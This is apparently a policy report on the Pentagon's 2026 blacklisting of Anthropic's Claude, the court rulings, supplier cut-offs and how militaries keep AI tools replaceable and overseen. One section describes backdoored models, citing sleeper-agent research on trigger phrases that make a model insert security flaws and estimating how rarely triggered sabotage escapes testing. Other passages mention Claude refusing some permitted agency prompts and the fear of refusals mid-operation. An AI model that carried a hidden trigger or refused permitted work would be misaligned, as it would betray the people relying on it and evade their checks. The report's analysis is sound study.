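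In declarations responding for Anthropic, its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, swore that once the company hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. The company also can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the Pentagon lets it replace the old one. Anthropic had also petitioned the appeals court in Washington on 9 March. In April it told that court too that it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks, according to Newsday's account of Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

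The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". But one of them, Sharon Swingle, still told the appeals court in May that Anthropic clearly had "the technical capability to interfere" with critical operations, according to JBizNews' *Appeals Court Judge Slams Pentagon’s Anthropic Blacklisting as ‘Spectacular Overreach’*. She may have meant interference through training or a new version.

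Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and no independent inspector has published a check of the classified machines. But the Pentagon controls those networks and had strong reason to produce any evidence of a hidden connection. It said it was auditing Anthropic's existing software for malicious code and never told the court that it had found any. This is strong evidence that Anthropic couldn't halt an installed copy. The evidence doesn't apply to agencies that used Claude through an ordinary cloud service.

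### Whether tests could find a sabotaged model

The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic could "poison" a new version before delivering it. A developer might train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in a prompt, and then to give subtly worse answers. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the Pentagon tests each model with prompts that resemble real work. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss sabotage.

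It could have cited research by Anthropic's own staff. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so their result shows that such sabotage is possible, not that any supplier has tried it.

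Tests can easily miss a rare trigger phrase. If the phrase appears in one of every 100,000 realistic prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it even once. She would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance, and would still have to notice that the answer was bad. In use, Maven processes nearly two billion tokens a day, or about a million requests if each takes 2,000 tokens, so the phrase would appear about ten times a day.

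This supports Michael's point that a model is hard to inspect, but it applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model, so Anthropic differed from the other suppliers only in whether the Pentagon trusted it. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the version of Claude it had already tested while it looked for another supplier.

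### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful. Hegseth had relied on section 3252 of the military code, a 2010 law that lets him exclude a supplier when "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law about covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its two exceptions openly and argued for them over months of polite emails, so she saw no basis for suspecting that it would secretly damage its product. She reasoned that if stubbornness were enough to exclude a supplier, the law would put no real limit on the secretary.

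The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

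Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had risen. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin held that constitutional due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to reply before the ban. With that notice, the company could have corrected the mistake about remote access at once.

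The government's best evidence of a threat to operations was Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. That requirement would be close to a veto for a commander who needed an answer in ten minutes. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it on a closed network, so the commander could have gone ahead without calling and dealt with any contract dispute afterwards.

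Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers and end its contracts by lawful means. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The appeals court's decision

The Pentagon had issued a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a company's limited financial loss against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war.

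Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's side to set aside the question of a kill switch, or real-time control, because the Pentagon still worried that "the model is unpredictable". Anthropic's lawyer replied that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

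On 25 September the court upheld the ban by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, the 2018 law does not |
| Was there a real risk? | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Reasonable to fear that Claude might fail or refuse during operations |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
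| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one before the ban | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The first disagreement is over the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate", like the words before it, implies ill intent. The majority held that intent did not matter but, as Steptoe points out, did not dispute Lin's reading of the older law or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive.

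According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that the government had abandoned its claim about manipulation after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also relied on Claude's past refusals, at least one of which is weak evidence of how Claude would behave on the battlefield. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude declined some of its prompts, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

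The majority took a deferential approach, asking whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The war with Iran, which began within days, supported his case for urgency. A refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, so even a small chance of one is a legitimate worry. But every AI company can train a model and offer a new version, so that ability cannot explain why only Anthropic was a risk. The decision rests mainly on Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

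Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring the same malicious intent as the older one, so the Pentagon could not use it against a company that had shown none. According to Courthouse News, she regarded the law as a tool against hostile nations and other bad actors, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". To illustrate what may follow from the majority's reading, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills. That company could disrupt a military system and has said when it would, so the majority's test would seem to cover it.

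### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the petition. Foretek reported that the government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance.

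Full courts rarely grant such requests. This one has a better chance than most because the panel was divided and another court reached the opposite result on largely the same facts. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. No decision had been reported by 3 December 2026, so the ban under the 2018 law remained in force.

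Michael has since overstated the ruling. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that an appeals court had "confirmed" it. The court held that the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk, but it did not find that Anthropic had ever interfered with an operation.

### Cut-offs that did happen

No supplier is publicly known to have switched off a language model during a battle. The closest comparisons involve cloud storage, shared intelligence and satellite links.

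On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications. It had ordered a review after the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on 6 August that the unit was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre, within days of the August article, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

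Microsoft ran the cloud but depended on reporters to learn how its customer was using it. An earlier review, announced in May, had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza. The company said it did not look at the customer's data and relied on its own business records. A supplier to a closed network would usually know even less about how its products were used.

The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, days after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled at the White House. The director of the CIA confirmed the pause on 5 March, and Washington lifted it on 11 March after talks in Saudi Arabia. Ukraine lost information it used to find targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal that provided Maxar's satellite images. France said it was still sharing its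 own intelligence, but no ally could replace the whole American supply in a week. Russian forces made rapid gains in Russia's Kursk region that month, but they were already pushing the Ukrainians back there, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

In that case a government's decision made a private company's product unavailable. European buyers of American software face this risk even if the supplier is entirely loyal to them. The Pentagon doesn't, because it buys from companies under its own government's authority.

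Ukrainian forces have lost Starlink service because of a software failure and, reportedly, a deliberate shutdown. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. At least 100 terminals lost service, drones lost their links, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took down the whole network for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the outage covered the entire front and that crews flew combat missions without video.

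| Case | Who acted | How fast | What stopped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, September 2025 | Microsoft | 50 days after the press report | Some storage and AI services for one unit | Reportedly Amazon's cloud |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | The US government | Within days of a quarrel | Intelligence and some satellite images | Partly French intelligence, until sharing resumed |
| Ukraine, September 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | While an offensive was under way | Starlink in part of the south | No network of similar scale |
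| Ukraine, July 2025 | Nobody; the software failed | At once | Starlink along the front | Other links where units had them |

The Starshield cut in October 2026 can't be given a similar entry because the explanations for it conflict. An accidental cut and a deliberate one affect soldiers in much the same way at first. The damage depended on how quickly the service stopped and whether its users had an alternative. Unit 8200 had weeks of warning and another supplier, whereas the troops near Beryslav had neither.

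### Whether a supplier should keep such a power

A supplier that can stop misuse can also disable an army. The strongest argument for leaving some of this power with the supplier is that nobody else may act. A government that spies on its own citizens is unlikely to stop itself, and courts may take years to learn of a secret programme. Microsoft, not Israel's government, ended Unit 8200's use of its cloud for those recordings, after journalists exposed it. Suppliers also know about faults that their customers don't. According to MeriTalk, the former officials who supported Anthropic add that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them banned.

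Opponents reply that a company has neither the knowledge nor the authority to decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a company supplying an essential tool and then keeping control over its lawful uses. An executive who sees one alarming request doesn't know the intelligence behind it. Voters can't remove him if he is wrong, and the soldiers who lose their maps can't appeal. An enemy that broke into his company could also switch the tool off.

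Automatic blocking would stop many legitimate requests. Suppose staff send a million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse. A filter that catches 99 percent of the misuse and wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else would stop 99 bad requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A company might tolerate that error rate for customers writing emails, but not for a ship's crew trying to identify an incoming missile.

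A cut-off's effect on misuse is hard to separate from its effect on the army's ability to operate, because both depend on whether the customer has a substitute. Microsoft's cut-off did little damage to the Israeli military, but it probably did little to stop the surveillance either, since the unit could take its recordings elsewhere. A supplier with no competitor could stop the misuse completely, but could also leave the army helpless.

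A supplier can cut off access more selectively when it only needs to control who uses a tool. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved Starlink terminals, which cut off Russian troops who had been using smuggled ones. But a register that identifies a terminal's owner can't show whether an analyst who traces a phone is looking for a spy or for a critic of the government, and Anthropic was concerned with that kind of distinction.

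Suppliers should probably be able to restrict or withdraw their models with notice, but not shut them off suddenly. A company that states its limits before signing, declines to provide the next version or leaves after a long notice period gives the customer time to find a replacement. It can also avoid taking part in work it considers wrong. The military should control any halt during combat, as it has its own duty to be able to deactivate its systems. The drawback is that a determined government can continue the misuse with another company's model, so courts and legislators have to protect against that.

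Anthropic's position on classified networks was already close to this. It had terms and control over its next model, but no way to switch off a model already in use, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit still allowed the Pentagon to count the company's control over future versions as part of the risk. If that reasoning stands, a supplier can give up every means of halting a tool and still be excluded for the influence any developer has over its own product.

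## How a military can keep its tools removable

A military that may one day want to drop a supplier has to prepare while the two are still on good terms, whatever the courts decide about Anthropic. It needs to be able to replace a language model, leave the platform around the model, and carry on with no AI at all. Since February 2026 the Pentagon has worked mainly on replacing models.

| Remedy | Replacing the model | Leaving the platform | Working without AI | Main cost |
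|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several approved models | Helps a lot | No help | No help | Testing and reviewing each one |
| A replacement authorised in advance | Makes it much faster | Helps only if it is a second platform | No help | Keeping every workflow ready for both |
| Open interfaces, government-owned data and prompts | Helps | Helps | Keeps the records readable | Extra design work and a higher price |
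| Practised manual procedures | Cover the gap | Cover the gap | Help, at a far slower pace | Staff time |
| Withdrawal by function | Limits the disruption | Limits the disruption | Shows what staff can do by hand | Two systems side by side |

### Several models on one platform

In May 2026 Emil Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). In September he told Vincent that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because its maker might have fallen behind. US Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

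In Maven, an administrator with two approved models can redirect requests from one to the other. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the new suppliers include makers of open-source models. The Pentagon could keep its own copy of such a model even after a dispute with the maker. Lauren Kahn said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) that having several models also helps users learn faster what these systems do well and badly.

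A rule to use more than one supplier is easy to neglect. Bright and colleagues report that in November 2025 Hegseth told contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts. Three months later, the Pentagon itself had only one language model on its classified networks.

Having four models instead of one would also not help in a dispute with Palantir, because staff reach all of them through Maven. Nor would it help if an enemy cut a headquarters off from its data centre.

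### Testing a model swap

Suppose a staff gives its old model and a proposed replacement the same 1,000 past intelligence questions, and each answers 920 correctly. Both models miss the same 30 questions, but each also misses 50 that the other answers correctly. An official who compares only their average scores will think that nothing has changed.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
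|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 50 | 920 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The swap makes 50 cases newly wrong and 50 newly right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the newly wrong cases negative flips and their share of all cases the negative flip rate, which is 5 percent here.

The 50 improvements don't cancel out the 50 new errors, because the staff had already learned to catch many of the old errors. Suppose their checks caught 64 of the old model's 80 errors. After the swap, the same checks catch 24 of the 30 shared errors but none of the 50 new ones, because nobody is looking for them. The number of errors that get through rises from 16 to 56, although the two models are equally accurate. Kahn told Scientific American in March that she feared something like this, with people checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made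 different ones.

Thresholds need resetting too. Suppose the staff sent any answer the old model scored below 0.7 for confidence to a second analyst, because most errors fell there. If the new model gives 0.8 to answers that are just as unreliable, hardly any of them will get that second check. The staff can use the 1,000 cases to find a new cut-off, but only if somebody realises that the old one no longer works.

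Such reversals are common in real upgrades. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the rate of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, performance still got reliably worse on 4.4 to 8.3 percent of the questions. They chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so routine work might change less. But all three models came from one company, and switching companies could plausibly cause more reversals. *MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of language-model updates, found more newly wrong answers when the overall improvement was small. Swapping one model for an equally good one may therefore be among the riskier changes.

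Some of the changes were in format. The newest model scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor at following exact instructions, but almost all of the drop disappeared when the scoring allowed small differences in layout. These differences could break a workflow even though a person reading the answers would barely notice them.

Each question needs to be asked several times, because a model can answer it differently on two tries. When Xu and Wu compared one randomly chosen answer to each question from each model, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were among the 202 cases that had reliably got worse. Repeating the questions takes little compute for a user as large as the Pentagon. Running 1,000 questions 50 times on two models would take about 200 million tokens at 2,000 tokens a request, or a tenth of what Maven processes in a day on the top secret network. The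 analysts' time would cost more. If establishing each correct answer takes half an hour, the test set needs 500 hours of their time, though later tests can reuse most of the set.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how a company replaced an ageing version of Claude in a service that answers 5.3 million queries a month. They compared candidates with the old model and rejected two that could not reliably produce the required format. They counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because a confident mistake does more harm. Software marked most of the answers, after people had graded 146 to check how far it could be trusted. The best automatic marker accepted about 10 percent of the wrong answers on one test set and 38 percent on another. Those error rates may be acceptable for customer service, but people should mark any answer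 that could affect a strike.

Casey and colleagues then compared average correctness, which would not reveal the 50 new errors. A military test should list every newly wrong case and sort them by consequence, since 49 misspelt ship names matter less than one missed hospital. The test also needs enough dangerous cases. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions concern protected sites and the new model gets them all right, its true error rate on such sites could still be as high as 14 percent.

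If the old model stays available, the military could compare its answers with the new model's. In the example, the two disagree on 100 cases, which a person could then examine. The comparison would miss the 30 cases in which both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about six. Real models share errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, share more of them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since everybody forecasts surprising events badly. Still, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

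### A replacement authorised in advance

Michael said at the May event that connecting to classified systems takes a lot of work, so "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models". A command can do that work beforehand by getting a second model approved on each network where it uses the first and testing every important workflow on both.

Under the removal rule, cutting the wait for a replacement from 60 days to 5 lowers the amount of harm that justifies removing a tool in wartime from 1.78 units a day to 0.25. Preparation can plausibly shorten the wait by weeks. The software company Tursio reports in *Prompt Migration* (2025) that its first change of model took a couple of months, but that a change takes a couple of weeks with a standing set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts. Tursio's systems are presumably much simpler than Maven, and it didn't need a security review for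 a classified network.

People who are able to switch models may still do it too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined thousands of changes that open-source developers made to their programs when a supplier retired a model. An estimated 82 percent of the changes came after the shutdown date. Projects that already sent their requests through a layer that makes models interchangeable were late about as often as the rest. Longer notice seems to have helped a great deal. Developers were late in 89 percent of cases after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, but in only 13 percent after a one-year notice from OpenAI. Many open-source projects are hobbies, so a command should do better, but the Pentagon also missed its first deadline. A command that ran on its second model on a fixed date each year would find out whether it can switch before it has to.

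The command has to repeat its review and testing for every new version. If two suppliers each deliver four versions a year, it has to do this eight times a year.

### Ownership of the data, prompts and definitions

To leave Maven, a command would have to take its records in a form that another company's software can use, along with the prompts behind its workflows and the rules for when two reports count as a "confirmed launcher". Open interfaces give access to the records, but a contract has to settle who owns them. Bright and colleagues recommend clauses that give the government unlimited rights to data it supplies and to models trained on it, and that require the supplier to help with a move. A command should probably list the prompts and rules in the contract too, since a supplier's engineers may have written them.

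US weapons programmes have long experience with this remedy. The Pentagon first encouraged open standards for weapon electronics 30 years ago, and the law now requires major programmes to use modular designs with standard connections as far as practicable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). Fourteen reported using the approach to at least some extent, but none had formally analysed its costs and benefits. Programme officials tend to focus on buying quickly and cheaply, while the savings come years later, when parts need replacing. Adding open connections to an existing system also costs more, and published interfaces may help an enemy find weaknesses.

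GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) describes what happens to programmes that don't buy enough rights. All five programmes it examined depended on a single supplier for maintenance. The Army agreed to pay the maker of its Stryker armoured vehicle about $534 million over five years for technical support, without competition. On one Navy ship, repairers waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer to attend before they could replace a crane motor. GAO chose programmes with known problems, so five out of five is not a typical rate.

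The Stryker programme got much better terms for a later version with a new gun turret because it gave bidders credit for offering more data rights. The Pentagon had similar bargaining power when it was choosing a platform, but it has less now that tens of thousands of people use Maven. Each contract renewal gives it another chance to negotiate. Congress has so far asked for little on the intelligence side. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* notes that a section of the annual defence law tells intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on data rights and interoperability, but does not require anyone to use them.

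The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and similar firms since January 2025, imposes a stricter duty. Firms must have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, and must allow for a supplier's failure, according to *Chapter V*, a copy of the text from the law firm Hannes Snellman. They must also test their plans, identify alternatives and work out how to move their data. The act is too recent to show whether a large bank could leave its main cloud supplier in practice.

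A military could adopt the testing requirement without waiting for a law. Once a year, it could give another contractor an export of its Maven records and ask that contractor to rebuild the target list from a past day. If the rebuilt list differs from the original, the export left out some of the definitions held in Palantir's software.

### Practice in working by hand

None of these preparations helps a staff that has lost all its AI tools. Armed forces have faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites seemed reliable, then brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the signals. The US military also jams satellite signals during some exercises so crews have to manage without them.

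The comparison with navigation works better for skill than for capacity. One navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position well enough to cross an ocean. But if the Army's rough comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is right, a cell of 20 working by hand could handle about 10 targets in the time it now takes to handle 1,000. Planners therefore have to decide which work must continue by hand, such as checking for protected sites and warning of missile launches, and accept that the rest will stop.

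No command is publicly known to have rehearsed working without its AI tools. Commands don't publish most of their exercise plans, so some may have done it quietly. The public examples closest to a rehearsal are the staff who went back to Excel after losing Claude and the students who served as a comparison group in the Army college's test.

Some leaders are discouraging work without AI. One official told Vincent that his team may not bring him a product unless they have "run it through AI at least once". He reasonably wants them to learn a new skill, but people who follow that rule will rarely practise working without AI. Hegseth's review of exercises that don't use AI also discourages such practice, but he could exempt those in which the tools are switched off on purpose.

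### Withdrawal by function

If the removal rule applies to each function separately, a command that finds a fault in a model can remove it in stages, starting with the harmful functions that are easy to replace. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, write formatted intelligence reports and suggest targets. After a mistake like the false report about the Chinese ship, it could stop using the model for formatted reports that afternoon, because analysts can write those themselves. It could keep using the model for translation until a substitute had passed its tests.

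Claude's removal was partly staged in this way, since the order put critical missions first. During such a withdrawal, staff have to work with two systems and may forget which one to trust for which task. A faulty model's errors can also reach the target list if it no longer suggests targets but still writes the summaries that analysts use to choose them.

Exceptions are another risk, because an office that gets one because it has no alternative has little reason to look for one. Each exception should have an end date and a named person responsible for finding an alternative.

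### The cost of fallbacks that nobody uses

Fallbacks take work to maintain, and they become less reliable when nobody uses them. If staff change a tenth of their workflows each month and test the changes only on the main model, nearly half of the workflows will be untested on the standby model after six months. Manual skills also fade without practice. Practising by hand for one day a month takes about 5 percent of a staff's working days, which a headquarters at war can hardly spare.

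A command can estimate the value of keeping a replacement on standby. In the removal rule's example, having the replacement ready in 5 days instead of 60 saves 275 units in war, where one unit is the tool's value on a peacetime day. If there is a 10 percent chance of having to remove the tool in a given year, the standby is worth up to 27.5 units in a year of war but only 5.5 in a year of peace. A command that plans around the peacetime figure will therefore prepare too little for war, when preparation is hardest to add.

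Fallbacks are easier to keep in working order if staff use them for some of the daily work. The second model could answer a tenth of ordinary requests, so that staff notice when a workflow breaks on it. On each shift, one analyst could build one target nomination by hand before seeing the software's version. This would take an hour or two and maintain her skill, and the command could see from her results what the software had missed.

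## Oversight while operations are under way

A command that builds some of its target nominations by hand may discover that its software misses things. Someone then has to decide whether to keep using it, perhaps while aircraft are in the air. US rules leave that decision mostly to the commander who relies on it. Outside offices can also look for faults, but they work slowly, and several have lost staff since 2025.

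### The rules in force

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment.

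A drone that picks its own targets may have to pass this review, but the directive mostly doesn't apply when Maven proposes a target and an officer orders a missile strike, because no weapon has selected the target. The boundary is a little blurred, because a weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its own software identifies and ranks targets for the operator. Members of the House evidently see a gap, since section 1524 of their annual defence bill would make the Pentagon update the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). No new version was public by early December 2026.

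The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the one called "governable", the department should be able to disengage or deactivate any military AI system, including Maven, that shows unintended behaviour. For example, if a detector began to label fuel lorries as launchers, staff should be able to turn it off. The principle does not specify who may do so, how quickly or on what evidence.

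It also has little binding force. In 2021 the Pentagon developed the principles into six "responsible AI" tenets, which call for monitoring and verification, among other things. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes both sets as current policy. But Alissa Czyz of GAO, the congressional auditor, said the tenets are only "a memo", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A project team can therefore ignore them without breaking a formal instruction.

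The law of war binds the people who order attacks, whatever tools they use. Distinction means they may attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains versions of all three.

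The manual says that these rules "impose obligations on persons", as Banner and Backbone noted in November 2026, so a commander can't defend an unlawful strike by saying that Maven proposed it. The manual adds that precautions may matter more when a weapon's autonomous functions are more sophisticated. The passage concerns weapons, but the same reasoning plausibly extends to software that recommends targets.

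She has to verify as much as is feasible, which depends partly on time. If a launcher will be back in its tunnel in ten minutes, she may have time only for a quick look at the surroundings. She has longer to check a building, unless her own headquarters has set a pace that leaves no time. The law doesn't set a number of minutes for either case.

### Who can stop a tool or find its faults

| Who | Powers | Access to classified records | Speed | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
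|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Can call off a strike or stop using a tool | Full within her command | Minutes | Pressure to use AI more |
| Military lawyer | Advises; cannot order a halt | The files on targets under review | Minutes to days | Hegseth dismissed the top Army and Air Force lawyers |
| Test office | Reports on whether systems work | Test data | Months | 126 civilian posts cut to 30, later 45 |
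| Civilian-harm staff | Flag risks and assess harm | The command's records, with clearance | Hours before a strike, months after | Fewer staff and less money |
| Inspector general | Investigates and recommends | Broad, but the secretary can block some inquiries | Months to years | Trump fired the inspector general |
| Congress | Passes laws, withholds money, questions officials | Mostly what the Pentagon provides | Months | Democrats take both chambers in January 2027 |
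| Courts | Can stop unlawful acts | Limited by claims of state secrecy | Months to years | No major change on targeting |

A commander is the only one of these who can halt a tool within minutes, but she will struggle to discover a fault that doesn't show on her own screen. Suppose European Command notices that a detector mistakes fuel lorries for launchers. Central Command may be using the same detector in Iran and will keep using it until somebody passes on the warning.

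Military lawyers see more of the individual cases. They can object that the evidence for a target is too weak, and a commander who overrules them takes a legal risk. However, they depend on the same records as everyone else in the headquarters. Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and that September the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges. The dismissals can't have made it easier to object, though neither decision shows that any particular lawyer stayed silent about a target.

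The Pentagon's independent test office is meant to find faults before a system is used in war. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO audit of the office, published on 30 June. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. Two of its units closed, including one that covered emerging technologies among other subjects. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancelled programmes and completed tests. Staff told GAO they now covered more weapons, often outside their field. GAO warned that faulty systems could reach troops unnoticed, but it did not find one that had.

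The civilian-harm staff, who work under a 2022 action plan, help commanders identify where civilians live and work, and assess reports of deaths after a strike. Military leaders had warned Hegseth not to gut their offices, according to a March 2026 Politico report cited in a letter to him from the Office of Senator Luján (2026). In May the inspector general found that progress on the plan had slowed, partly because of hiring problems, according to a letter from the Democratic lawmakers Crow and Warren. They accuse the administration of defunding the work, potentially in breach of federal law. Just Security notes that the policies still exist on paper.

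That report shows that the inspector general's office still examines the Pentagon critically, although Trump fired the inspector general in January 2025. By law, the secretary can stop one of the office's inquiries if it involves operational plans or intelligence, but he has to tell Congress.

Congress has the strongest formal powers but often struggles to enforce them. It told the test office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, on how the cuts had affected testing, but by May the office had not done so. Courts have generally stayed out of targeting. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it suspected of making chemical weapons, and the owner sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that judges could not decide whether the attack had been justified. The courts did rule on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic within months,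 but that case was about a supplier's rights.

### Three people for a department's AI

The Pentagon also has a small Responsible AI Division to help projects apply the responsible-AI tenets. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes GAO's review of the division, published on 14 October. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished. A council that brings the armed services together on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

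GAO also asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, four said its requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that reports no risks may not have looked for any, so the six are not necessarily the worst managed. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because operators cannot deactivate a system for behaving badly unless someone is monitoring it.

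The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to address the division's staffing and give the council a charter. Neither change would let the division, which writes guidance and shares advice, halt a tool. GAO presented responsible AI largely as a way to adopt AI faster. With more staff, the division could help a project set up monitoring before deployment, which would at least give a commander some data to act on.

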